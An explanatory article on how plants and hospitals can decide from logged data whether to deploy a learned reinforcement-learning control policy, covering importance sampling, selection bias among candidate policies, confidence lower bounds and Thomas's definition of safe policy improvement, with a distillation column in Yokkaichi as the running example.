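# When to trust a learned control policy: high-confidence guarantees from logged data in risk-averse industries

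## Learned control policies, logged data and the decision to deploy

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions. At each step it observes the situation, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total reward. Researchers have used the method on games, robots, advertising and drug dosing, and since 2022 a few chemical and gas plants have used it to operate their valves. The program learns a control policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The equipment's owner must then decide whether to let the policy run the equipment, usually before the policy has run anything except a simulation.

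### A controller for a distillation column

At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, the synthetic rubber maker ENEOS Materials uses a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by boiling point, to extract butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Staff have to keep the liquid level in the column steady, because swings can harm the product, and they want to use little steam, because steam is expensive. Changes in the weather make both harder. According to *"A world's first" is now routine*, an account by Yokogawa, which supplied the plant's new controller, the conventional automation could not manage two key valves, so operators set them by hand. In January 2022 the new controller, which uses reinforcement learning, took them over.

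In a simplified version of that column, a controller reads the level, the temperatures and the steam flow once a minute, then sets two valves. Its *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, or to probabilities of actions. For example, when the level is 4 percent above target, the policy might open the drain valve one notch with probability 0.7 and otherwise leave it alone. The probability that a policy π takes action a after observing s is usually written π(a|s).

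An engineer decides what earns a reward. Suppose each minute earns up to 1 point if the level is within 5 percent of target and the product meets its specification, with a deduction for steam use. If one episode is an eight-hour shift, its *trajectory* is the ordered record of 480 observations, 480 actions and 480 rewards. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one trajectory, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A shift that collects 400 of its 480 possible points has a return of about 0.83.

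The general recipe has one more ingredient, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes late rewards count for less when it is below 1. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation, writes the return of a trajectory with L steps as

G = (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(L−1)r_L − G_min) / (G_max − G_min),

where G_min and G_max are the lowest and highest values that the discounted sum could take. For the column γ is 1, G_min is 0 and G_max is 480.

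Feed and weather vary, so the same policy earns different returns on different shifts. Its *expected return* is the average it would earn over infinitely many trajectories, so a finite log can only provide an estimate.

The operators' way of setting the valves is also a policy, even if nobody wrote it down. It is the *old policy*, which produced the logs and which the research literature calls the behavior policy. The learned controller being considered for deployment is the *new policy*, or evaluation policy in the literature. Both are scored with the same reward, so a lot depends on the engineer's choice of reward. In a statement that Yokogawa (2023) published, Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the Yokkaichi algorithm jointly with Yokogawa, called the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning. If the reward leaves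 out something that matters to the plant, a policy with a high expected return may still run the plant badly.

### Why the operator cannot simply try it

The simplest way to estimate the new policy's expected return is to run it for a few hundred shifts and average the results. A chess program can be tested this way without harm, but every trial shift on a real column is a production shift, and a mediocre policy will waste steam and make product that nobody can sell.

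A bad policy can do far worse. On March 23, 2005, while restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery, operators pumped flammable liquid into a distillation tower for over three hours without drawing any off. Alarms and instruments gave false indications, the 170-foot tower overfilled, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapor exploded. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), 15 people died, 180 were injured and financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion. People ran the tower, and no learned controller was involved, but they lost control of the liquid level in a column, the same quantity that the Yokkaichi controller regulates. One accident doesn't show how often they happen, but it shows how large the losses can be compared with the benefit of a smaller steam bill.

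The same difficulty is more serious in medicine, where trying a worse policy means giving patients worse treatment. Thomas uses the example of a sometimes fatal disease for which doctors already follow a treatment policy, but past records suggest a better one. Steier (2025) similarly argues in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that a clinical trial cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges.

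Some plants do test learned controllers on live equipment. At Yokkaichi, the controller first learned on a simulator. Operators then entered its proposed valve settings into the control system by hand, and after that it controlled the column directly for 35 consecutive days. The plant had separate safety instrumentation and could switch back to its normal control system at any time. Even so, one of the plant's staff told Yokogawa that several operators phoned during that period to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia also moved several reinforcement-learning controllers from a simulator to the plant in steps, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*. A careful operator with a good fallback can therefore run a trial, but someone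 must first judge that the policy is fit to try on the real valves. At that point, the richest evidence about the real column is usually the record of how it behaved under the old policy.

### Estimating the new policy's return from the old policy's logs

*Off-policy evaluation* uses data from one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes it as particularly relevant to industry, because deploying an untested policy there is risky and expensive.

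Averaging the logged returns estimates the expected return of the old policy, but the new policy would make some choices more often and others less often. The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each logged trajectory by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to produce it than the old one.

A single decision shows why this works. Suppose the level is high and the controller can either open the drain valve or hold it where it is. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each action has a fixed return.

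| Action | Old policy's probability | New policy's probability | Weight (new ÷ old) | Return | Weight × return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Hold | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The old policy's expected return is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, and the new policy's is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If the new policy has never controlled the valve and the only data are 100 logged decisions by the old one, 20 "open" and 80 "hold", the average of the weighted returns is (20 × 2.7 + 80 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.74, which equals the new policy's expected return.

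The agreement is no accident of the numbers. The old policy takes action a with probability π_old(a), and the weight divides by that same probability, so the two cancel:

Σ π_old(a) × [π_new(a) / π_old(a)] × G(a) = Σ π_new(a) × G(a),

where the sum runs over the actions. The right-hand side is the definition of the new policy's expected return.

The equality holds for the average over infinitely many decisions, but any actual log is a finite sample. If the log had happened to contain 25 "open" decisions out of 100 instead of 20, the estimate would have been 0.86, and with 15 it would have been 0.62.

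A whole shift has 480 decisions, each of which affects what the controller sees next. The probability of a full trajectory is therefore a long product. It starts with the probability of the initial conditions. Each minute then contributes the probability that the policy takes the action it took, and the probability that the column responds, and pays a reward, as it did. Divide the trajectory's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. The initial conditions and the column's responses appear identically above and below the line, because the physics of the column does not depend on who turned the valve, and they drop out. Only the policies' own choices remain:

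w = π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁) × π_new(a₂|s₂)/π_old(a₂|s₂) × … × π_new(a_L|s_L)/π_old(a_L|s_L).

This product w is the *importance weight* of the trajectory, and w × G is its *importance-weighted return*. If a controller faced the decision in the table twice in a row, and the log showed "open" followed by "hold", the weight would be 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The earlier argument for averaging over single actions also applies to whole trajectories. The estimate from n logged trajectories is the mean of their importance-weighted returns.

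The cancellation makes the method attractive to a plant because it removes the need for a model of the column's chemistry. The method needs only the logged returns and the two policies' action probabilities. Thomas proves that the cancellation also holds when the controller observes only part of the column's state, as is normal with a limited number of sensors.

Importance weighting requires that the column still behave as it did when the logs were made, that the old policy sometimes took every action the new one would take, and that somebody know the old policy's probabilities. Those probabilities are hard to know at a place like Yokkaichi, where the old policy was a crew of people. Ordinary automation is no easier to work with, because most industrial controllers always give the same output for the same reading, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems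 Engineering* points out. A trajectory's weight falls to zero once the new policy would never have made the logged choice. Because w is a product of hundreds of ratios, a few trajectories can also have enormous weights, which gives importance-weighted returns a heavy upper tail.

### Whose loss it is

Suppose the learned policy's estimated performance on the column is better than what the operators achieve by hand. Whether that is enough to justify deploying the policy depends on who is evaluating the estimate.

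The developer who proposes the policy may be an outside vendor or the company's own data science group. The user may be the company that runs the column or a hospital considering a dosing policy. An insurer covers the damage, and a regulator may have to give permission. All of them would like the policy to work, but each stands to lose something different if it fails.

In an invented example, a good policy saves a plant $1 million a year in steam, and a bad one causes $50 million of damage. Deployment then pays on average only if the chance that the policy is bad is below 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. A vendor who gains $1 million if the policy works, and loses about as much in refunds and reputation if it fails, comes out ahead on average at any chance of failure below one half. The plant and the vendor could therefore agree on every number in the evaluation and still disagree about whether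 to deploy. A risk-averse plant would require a chance even lower than 2 percent, because a loss that could close it does more harm than the dollar value reflects. Not deploying usually costs little. According to *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which deals with industrial processes, a wrong decision to deploy can cause safety violations, while declining to deploy costs only what it takes to keep running the fallback controller.

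Insurers and regulators have even less reason to gamble, because the savings go to somebody else. An insurer collects the same premium whether or not the column uses less steam. A regulator gets no share of the savings but takes much of the blame for an accident. In its report on Texas City, the CSB criticized OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, which had inspected the refinery several times without identifying the likelihood of a catastrophe. The heaviest losses can also fall on people with no say in the decision. According to the same report, those killed were contractors working in and around temporary trailers, and 43,000 people had to stay indoors. BP paid OSHA a fine of $21 million, then the largest in the agency's history.

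The developer also knows more than the buyer, because it chose the reward, built the simulator and saw the versions that failed. *CORE-RL* (2026) considers a buyer who receives the vendor's policy as a black box and wants a guaranteed minimum level of performance. The published results from Yokkaichi show why a buyer might want that guarantee. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials reported a 40 percent cut in steam use compared with manual control. The figure may well be right, but Yokogawa sells the controller. The standard that Steier sets for a policy learned from hospital records would also suit a plant. It requires a certificate, at a stated level of confidence, that the policy improves on current practice before it is deployed.

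### Where the demand for guarantees came from

The demand took its present form in 2015, and came from online advertising more than heavy industry. Philip Thomas, a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, was working with Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh of Adobe Research on policies that choose which advertisement a website visitor sees, where a bad policy can be expensive. Existing methods could estimate a new policy's expected return but attached no confidence to the estimate. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to turn importance-weighted returns into a lower confidence bound, a number that exceeds the true expected return with at most a chosen probability. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same three, called a learning algorithm safe if it returns a policy worse than a baseline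 with probability at most δ, where the user chooses both the baseline and δ. Thomas's dissertation joined the two problems and formally defined the first as *high-confidence off-policy evaluation*. It credits earlier attempts at confidence bounds by Mannor and colleagues in 2007 and Bottou and colleagues in 2013. Thomas saw the main contribution as the argument that such guarantees were achievable at all, and regarded the methods themselves as secondary.

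*Hi-CoLA* (2026) continues this line of work by applying the idea to buses that can leave their fixed route. It compares a policy with a baseline and certifies whether to deploy it. Industry has been slower to adopt the idea. According to *DEPLOY-RL*, reinforcement learning rarely reaches production in safety-critical settings because operators lack deployment criteria with statistical guarantees, not because the algorithms perform poorly. Yokkaichi is one of the exceptions, but the supplier's accounts describe a simulator, watchful operators and independent safety instruments, and do not mention a statistical bound.

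## Why an estimated average return is not enough to deploy on

Suppose the operators of the distillation column earn an average return of 0.70, and a vendor offers a learned policy with an estimated return of 0.74. The vendor's figure is a *point estimate*, a single number with no statement of how wrong it may be. It can be badly wrong even if everyone who worked on it was careful and honest, so the plant's decision is harder than it would be if 0.74 were the policy's true expected return.

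### Equal estimates, unequal evidence

The same estimate can rest on a lot of evidence or hardly any, and importance weighting makes the difference unusually large. In the earlier valve example, each logged "open" tripled a trajectory's weight and each "hold" halved it. If the controller faces that choice 20 times in a row, a trajectory's weight can range from about one millionth to about 3.5 billion.

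A typical trajectory from the old policy, which opens the drain one time in five, contains 4 "open" decisions and has a weight of 3⁴ × 0.5¹⁶, or about 0.001. The same cancellation that makes importance sampling work makes the weights average exactly 1 over infinitely many trajectories, so a few must be enormous. A trajectory with 12 "open" decisions, which is typical of the new policy, has a weight of 3¹² × 0.5⁸, or about 2,076. Only about one in 10,000 trajectories from the old policy has 12 or more "open" decisions, but these account for about 60 percent of the average weight.

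Suppose the plant has 1,000 such trajectories and, to isolate the effect of the weights, that each has a return of 0.7. The new policy's expected return is then also 0.7. About nine times in ten, the log contains no trajectory with 12 or more "open" decisions, and the estimate averages about 0.28. If the log contains one with exactly 12, the estimate jumps to about 1.7, although no return can exceed 1. The method is unbiased in the sense that its errors would cancel over infinitely many logs, but the plant has only one. Thomas and colleagues observed the same long upper tail in a simulated driving problem, where 100,000 weighted returns averaged about 0.19 and the largest was about 316.

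The usual measure of an estimate's precision is its *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Because returns lie between 0 and 1, the variance of a weighted return can't exceed the average squared weight, E[w²], so for n logged trajectories

standard error ≤ √(E[w²] / n).

*CASP* (Chapagain, 2026), a method for choosing between recommender systems, uses the average squared weight to measure how heavily a policy relies on choices that are rare in the logs. In the valve example, this average is 0.2 × 3² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 2 for one decision. It doubles with every further decision and reaches about a million after 20.

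Two candidates, A and B, could each have an estimate of 0.74 from 1,000 trajectories. If A's average squared weight is 2, its standard error is at most 0.045. If B's is 20, its standard error could be as large as 0.14, more than three times the improvement the vendor is offering.

### The best-looking candidate is partly the luckiest

A vendor rarely evaluates a single policy. It trains several, with different settings, and offers the one with the highest estimate.

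Suppose 20 candidates all have a true expected return of 0.70, equal to the baseline, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard error of 0.03. Any one estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but a candidate usually needs an overestimate to rank first. On average, the highest of the 20 estimates is 1.87 standard errors above the true return, at about 0.756. The vendor then reports an improvement of about 0.056, although the candidate is no better than the baseline.

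The figure of 1.87 is the average maximum of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows slowly with the number of candidates, but it never stops growing:

| Candidates, all truly at 0.70 | Average excess of the highest estimate, in standard errors | Average highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.725 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.756 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.775 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.797 |

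*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for business decisions in general: when someone picks the option with the highest unbiased estimate, its true value will on average fall short of that estimate. The shortfall shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest. A correction to the paper's figures (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts it at 0.85 standard errors for three equal options, 0.54 when the true values are one standard error apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. The curse is therefore worst among nearly equal candidates. Choosing the wrong one of these makes little difference, but replacing a proven controller with any of them may do great harm.

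Unlike the candidates in the example, real candidates usually share one log, so their errors are correlated, which weakens the curse. Their standard errors also differ, which strengthens it. If 19 of the 20 candidates have a standard error of 0.03 and the last has 0.14, the last one ranks first about 35 percent of the time, instead of the 5 percent that its true value would justify, and when it does, its estimate averages about 0.85. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) explains that choosing the highest importance-weighted estimate can lead to a bad policy because the candidates with the least evidence produce the most extreme scores.

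A vendor may also undercount the candidates that reinforcement learning generates. A policy's performance tends to rise and fall during training, so every saved version is a candidate. Developers usually keep either the last version or the best of those they evaluated periodically. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) found that both methods could miss the best version by a considerable margin on standard simulated control tasks. *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported the tenth percentile of performance across late versions, because a practitioner has to stop training at some arbitrary point and deploy whatever is there. It argued that a mean would conceal the risk of receiving a bad version.

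A few live trials may not help. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that some policies for a simulated hopping robot had mediocre average scores but higher best scores than the consistently better policies. When a simulated user tried each policy once, the chance of preferring one of these "distractors" rose with the number of policies tried. Evaluating the winner on data that played no part in choosing it does remove the bias. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studied how organizations allocate a limited number of treatments and found that only separating the data used for selection and evaluation dealt with the optimism.

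### How likely harm must be before deployment stops paying

Even an unbiased, reasonably precise estimate of average return doesn't give the plant the probability of harm, which it needs to decide whether to deploy. In the earlier example, with $1 million to gain and $50 million to lose, deployment paid on average only if that probability was below about 2 percent. For any gain g and loss l, the threshold is g / (g + l). Applying this rule to candidates A and B requires a definition of harm, which we take here to be a true expected return below 0.60. If the errors are roughly normal, B's standard error is the full 0.14, and the plant knows nothing else about either policy, the probability of harm is about 0.1 percent for A and 16 percent for B.

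| | Policy is sound | Policy is harmful | Average result for A (0.1% harm) | Average result for B (16% harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | +$1 million | −$50 million | +$0.95 million | −$7.2 million |
| Keep the old controller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both candidates have an estimated return of 0.74. The plant should deploy one and reject the other, but it can't determine which from these estimates.

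The threshold is lower if the plant's owner is risk-averse. A common way to model risk aversion is to value money logarithmically, so that losing half of one's wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps. Under this model, the threshold falls to about 0.9 percent for an owner with $60 million in total.

A lower confidence bound doesn't directly give p either, but unlike a point estimate, it limits how often bad policies pass. If the plant deploys only policies whose bound reaches the baseline, a policy that is truly worse than the baseline passes with probability at most δ. The chance that a policy that has passed is harmful also depends on how many bad policies vendors submit, so a δ of 0.05 can't be compared directly with the 2 percent threshold.

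Rare accidents also barely change an average return. Suppose a policy earns 0.75 on every shift except one in a thousand, when it causes an accident and earns 0. Its expected return is 0.749. With three shifts a day, that is roughly one accident a year. A plant with a perfect estimate of the average would still see no problem, so it may also want to bound CVaR, the average return over the worst X% of trajectories.

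### Estimators that disagree on the same logs

The estimates so far have come from one method, but there are several, and they can give different answers from the same data. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories, which makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias. *Fitted Q evaluation* uses no weights and instead trains a function to predict how much reward will follow each action if the new policy chooses every later action. *Doubly robust* methods use such predictions and apply importance weights only to correct their errors.

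*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) provides a small example from health insurance, where insurers decide in advance whether to approve a treatment. It applied two of these methods to four learned policies. Weighted importance sampling ranked the policy trained with DPO first, at −0.012, and the one trained with IQL second, at −0.021. Fitted Q evaluation reversed their order, with IQL at −0.17 and DPO at −0.34. For a third policy, the two estimates were −0.055 and −2.22. When the IQL policy was run, it earned a positive return, although both methods had estimated a negative one.

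One response is to report several estimates together. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four for each policy because each estimation method balances bias and variance differently. This is better than reporting only the highest estimate, but agreement among the four is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four methods use data from the same patients, with the same gaps in which treatments doctors tried.

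It is also hard to tell which estimator is most accurate, because real logs seldom include the true value being estimated. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* compared estimators on three randomized datasets, using a reference value computed from data. When the reference came from separate data instead of the data the estimators used, every estimator's measured error rose by 48 to 114 percent. This increase was several times the difference between the estimators, so most of the measured error came from the reference.

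Simulated tasks avoid this problem, since researchers can run each policy and measure its actual return. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, used them to show that the most accurate estimator need not be the safest to act on. In their toy example, estimator X undervalues some good policies and estimator Y overvalues some bad ones. Both have the same mean squared error (11.3) and rank correlation with the truth (0.413), and both rank the best policy first. But anyone who tries out the top three policies will run worse ones if they use Y's ranking.

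Their proposed measure, SharpeRatio@k, adapts a ratio that investors use to compare return with risk. An estimator nominates its k highest-scoring policies for live trials. The score is

SharpeRatio@k = (true return of the best nominee − true return of the old policy) / standard deviation of the nominees' true returns.

An estimator scores well on SharpeRatio@4 if its shortlist contains a real improvement and the shortlisted policies don't vary wildly in performance. Kiyohara and colleagues identified the best estimator under each measure in 70 trials, made up of ten random repetitions of each of seven simulated control tasks. In each trial of the continuous-control tasks, five estimators scored ten candidate policies using 10,000 logged trajectories. The best estimator by SharpeRatio@4 was also the best by regret, which is how far the top-ranked policy falls short of the truly best one,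 in only 8 of the 70 trials. It differed from the best estimator by rank correlation in 29.

In the mountain car task, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, three different estimators ranked best depending on the measure. The estimator that ranked best on mean squared error and regret had a nearly worst-case policy among its first four choices. No estimator was best everywhere, and the more sophisticated doubly robust methods didn't consistently beat the simpler ones.

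SharpeRatio@k has limits as a guide for a plant. It treats a spread of good results as risk, the same as a spread of bad ones. It is also designed for companies that can try several policies live. For a plant with one column, k is 1, so the standard deviation is zero and the ratio is undefined. Computing the score also requires the true returns, so researchers can use it to compare estimators, but a plant can't use it to certify a particular policy. The benchmark's more lasting result is that an estimator's record of accuracy doesn't show that the policies it ranks highest are safe to run.

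### Using a lower bound as the test for deployment

If point estimates are unreliable, using a lower bound to decide what to deploy should lead to fewer bad deployments but also rule out some good ones. Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, measured both effects. They collected data from a half-trained policy that took a random action 30 percent of the time, then trained new policies on part of the data and evaluated them on the rest. In the mountain car task, they did this ten times in succession, each time with 20 new trajectories for training and 280 for evaluation, and repeated the whole experiment 40 times. They also used a second task with a swinging pendulum.

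They used the *bootstrap* to get a lower bound. They drew 2,000 new datasets (224 for the doubly robust estimator, which is slow to compute) at random from the evaluation data, with replacement, and computed the estimate on each. The lower bound was the 5th percentile of these estimates. They considered a policy ready to deploy once this bound exceeded the old policy's average return.

In mountain car, some point estimates for a policy that imitated the logged actions were higher than its true return, which Abdelwahed and colleagues measured by running the policy for 1,000 episodes. The lower bounds exceeded the true return no more than the intended 5 percent of the time, with two slight exceptions. This is encouraging, but the evidence is fairly coarse because each failure in 40 repetitions adds 2.5 percentage points to the error rate. The bootstrap also has no finite-sample guarantee, and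 Radi, Hanna and colleagues warn in an earlier version of the work, *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (2022), that its error rate may be higher than δ.

Whether any learned policy qualified depended heavily on the estimator used to compute the bounds. One qualified by the fourth round when the bounds were based on a learned model of the task or on a doubly robust method, but none ever did with weighted importance sampling, although several were in fact better than the old policy. In mountain car, where each time step subtracts one point, the weighted importance sampling bounds differed from the true return by 29 to 49 points on average, compared with 6 to 23 for the other two kinds.

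Abdelwahed and colleagues also tried the method on the hospital records of 19,418 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under weighted importance sampling, the point estimate for a learned treatment policy was slightly above the doctors' average result, but the lower bound was not. A hospital would therefore have switched to the policy if it relied on the estimate, but not if it relied on the bound. Under the doubly robust method, however, both the estimate and the bound eventually exceeded the doctors' average. Nobody knows which answer was right, because nobody treated patients with the policy. The bounds were also weaker than their 95 percent label suggests, because the researchers checked the policy 20 times against the same test patients. A bound therefore does not fully resolve disagreement between estimators. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly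 criticizes most confidence intervals in the field for depending on modeling assumptions and giving no reliable warning when the data are inadequate.

That experiment tested whether to deploy a given policy. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi et al., 2024) compares the two approaches as ways of choosing between policies. Sakhi and colleagues turned 11 classification datasets into one-step decision problems and generated logs with a deliberately faulty old policy. The candidates were the old policy, an ideal one, and two that an algorithm had learned from the logs. Over 110 trials, choosing by point estimate sometimes selected a policy worse than the old one. Choosing by the best guaranteed performance never did, and when it used the tightest bound, this method found the best policy about as often as the better of the two point estimates.

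Caution had almost no downside in that setting. But the decisions had only one step, and the researchers knew the old policy's probabilities exactly. The candidates also included the old policy, so a cautious rule always had a safe option. A 480-minute shift on a distillation column has many steps, and the old policy's exact probabilities are unknown.

### The case for simply maximizing the average

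Many owners would be right to deploy on an estimated average return alone. Suppose a company runs advertising on 1,000 websites and has a new policy for each. Every policy has an estimated gain of $10,000 a year with a standard error of $20,000, the errors are independent, and the estimates are right on average. A 95 percent lower bound on each gain is about −$23,000, so a company that insists on a bound above zero will reject all 1,000 policies. If it deploys them all instead, it will lose money on about 31 percent of the sites but gain about $10 million a year in total, with a standard error of $632,000, so an overall profit is almost certain.

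Keeping the old policy isn't automatically safe either. If doctors' present treatment is poor, patients die while the hospital waits for a tighter bound. Abdelwahed and colleagues' importance-sampling bounds would have delayed real improvements indefinitely. Chapagain acknowledges that cautious selection doesn't always find the highest-value policy, and proves that the possible loss in value is largest when the logs poorly represent the best policy. Building caution into training doesn't always help either. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) tested several pessimistic training objectives, and none outperformed a simpler method at any strength of pessimism.

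The objection holds for an owner, such as the advertiser, who makes many separate decisions, can absorb the worst of them, and can reverse a mistake before it gets expensive. It doesn't hold for a company with one column, which doesn't have 999 other outcomes to average over. It may not hold for a company with 200 columns either, if they all run the same vendor's policy. A flaw in the reward or the simulator would then affect every column at once, so the 200 deployments would carry much the same risk as a single very large one.

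Even the advertiser needs more than a list of point estimates, because it too suffers from the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to pull each estimate toward its prior expected value before comparing the options, with a stronger pull on noisier estimates. Suppose past experience suggests that candidates' true returns vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.03. A winner with an estimate of 0.756 and a standard error of 0.03 is corrected halfway back, to 0.728. A winner with an estimate of 0.85 and a standard error of 0.14 is corrected to only 0.707. An owner who cares only about the highest average would therefore prefer the first candidate, but needs the standard errors to work that out.

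Lower bounds are useful even to an owner who is indifferent to risk. Suppose the bounds hold for every candidate policy at once and the owner picks the policy with the highest bound. That policy's true value is at least its own bound, which is at least the bound of the truly best policy. The owner therefore loses no more than the gap between the best policy's true value and its bound, as *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) proves. If the logs cover the best policy well, that gap is small, even if they cover the others poorly. Choosing by the highest estimate lacks this protection, because a poorly covered policy whose value is overestimated by chance can be chosen over a better one.

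An owner can also choose how cautious to be by adjusting δ. If an estimate's errors are symmetric, setting δ to 0.5 makes the lower bound equal to the estimate, and the advertiser might be content with a δ close to that. The owner of a plant that could lose $50 million on one decision would choose a far smaller δ and accept sometimes rejecting a better controller.

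## Stating what must be guaranteed, and to whom

Before anyone computes a lower bound for the column, the plant has to make four choices: which quantity to guarantee, what baseline it must reach, what probability δ of a wrong guarantee to accept, and what will run the column if no policy passes. The vendor can advise, but the plant should choose because it bears the loss.

### The quantity, the baseline, δ and the fallback

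The guarantee is usually a bound on the expected return over the kinds of episodes in the logs. If a plant logged only ordinary eight-hour shifts, the bound does not cover restarts like the one at Texas City.

The baseline may be a fixed number, such as 0.70, or the old policy's true expected return, which nobody knows exactly. A plant may also add a margin, because replacing a controller takes money and staff time even when the new one works.

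To help with the choice of δ, Thomas proposes a *risk quantification plot*, which shows the lower bound for every δ between 0 and 1. One such plot used an advertising simulator trained on data from a large company's website. The old policy had a click rate of 0.432 percent. From 100,000 logged trajectories, the estimate for the new policy was 0.484 percent and the 95 percent lower bound was 0.447 percent. The new policy's true rate in the simulator was 0.496 percent. An executive can see from the whole curve how much confidence they would have to give up for a higher guaranteed click rate. A single 95 percent bound doesn't show how bad the policy might be in the cases where the bound is wrong.

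Each bound on the plot holds with its own stated probability, but that probability doesn't cover all the bounds holding at once. A manager who chooses δ after seeing where the policy passes therefore loses the guarantee stated for that δ. The same is true of a manager who lowers the plant's baseline from 0.70 to 0.68 after seeing a bound of 0.69. All four choices should be written down before anyone sees the results.

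The fallback also needs to be planned in advance. At Yokkaichi, operators could always go back to setting the valves by hand. A plant that has already reassigned the operators who can do this will find it hard to reject a policy, whatever the bound.

### Safe and semi-safe algorithms

The 2015 definition of a safe algorithm by Thomas and colleagues makes these choices precise. Write ρ(π) for the expected return of policy π and ρ₋ for the baseline. An algorithm that receives a log and proposes a policy is *safe* if

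Pr(the algorithm returns a policy π with ρ(π) < ρ₋) ≤ δ.

The probability reflects chance in the log, which would have been different under other weather and feed conditions. "Algorithm" means every step from the log to the proposal, including any search through thousands of candidates. A vendor therefore can't meet the definition by testing each candidate separately at the 5 percent level and offering whichever one passes.

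Under the definition, a safe algorithm may assume only that the environment is a *partially observable Markov decision process*. In such a process, the starting conditions, the responses to each action and the rewards follow fixed probabilities, but the controller may observe only part of the environment's state. The guarantee must also hold whatever settings the user chooses for the algorithm.

A *semi-safe* algorithm would be safe if a further assumption, which is false but reasonable, were true. The assumption is usually that the average of the importance-weighted returns is normally distributed, which is never exactly true but becomes a good approximation when there are enough trajectories.

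Thomas and colleagues compared the two kinds of guarantee on artificial data with a long upper tail, like that of importance-weighted returns. They computed 95 percent lower bounds on the average from between 20 and 2,000 samples, and repeated this 100,000 times. A 95 percent lower bound may exceed the true average up to 5 percent of the time. Bounds from the method without extra assumptions never did, so they were much lower than necessary. Bounds from Student's t-test, which assumes normality, had an error rate below 5 percent with small samples and approached 5 percent as the sample grew. A version of the bootstrap stayed around 5 percent throughout. In a similar experiment in Thomas's dissertation, with a million repetitions, the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5 percent.

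A semi-safe method may thus certify a good policy with far less data, but its error rate is only approximately δ. Thomas and colleagues defend this by noting that the environment rarely has fixed probabilities either. Advertisers retrain their policies daily because visitors' behavior drifts, and a column's trays slowly foul. The error from a slightly wrong bell curve may be small by comparison. That is a fair point about which error is larger, but the two can add up, and the plant can reduce only the bell-curve error by collecting more data. When a bad policy could lose $50 million, the assumption-free bound is worth trying first.

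### Why "no solution found" must be an allowed answer

Suppose a plant sets its baseline at 0.95, but no policy could earn more than 0.90 on its column. An algorithm that always returns a policy will then return a bad one every time. The same problem arises with a sensible baseline and a log of only ten shifts, because good policies may exist but the algorithm cannot reliably tell them from bad ones. An algorithm can meet its guarantee in these situations only if it is allowed to return "no solution found", which leaves the fallback controller in charge.

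A candidate policy is rejected when the log does not show, at the chosen δ, that it performs at least as well as the baseline. A rejected candidate may still be as good as the baseline or better, and more data or a different method of computing the bound might reverse the verdict.

The definition limits only one kind of mistake, so an algorithm that always returns "no solution found" meets it even though it is useless. A buyer should also ask how often the algorithm returns a policy when a good one exists. In one of Thomas's simulated experiments, the safe algorithms returned a policy in every trial once they had 5,000 trajectories. A plant that runs three shifts a day and logs one trajectory per shift would need about four and a half years to collect that many, though other problems may need more or fewer trajectories.

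### What 95 percent confidence means

Thomas describes an executive who asks a researcher for a 95 percent lower bound on a new policy's performance, and the researcher computes 0.8. The policy's expected return is a fixed but unknown number, and the computed bound is fixed too, so the return is either at least 0.8 or below it. It is therefore wrong to report that the policy will perform at 0.8 or better with probability 0.95, a reading Thomas often met when presenting the work.

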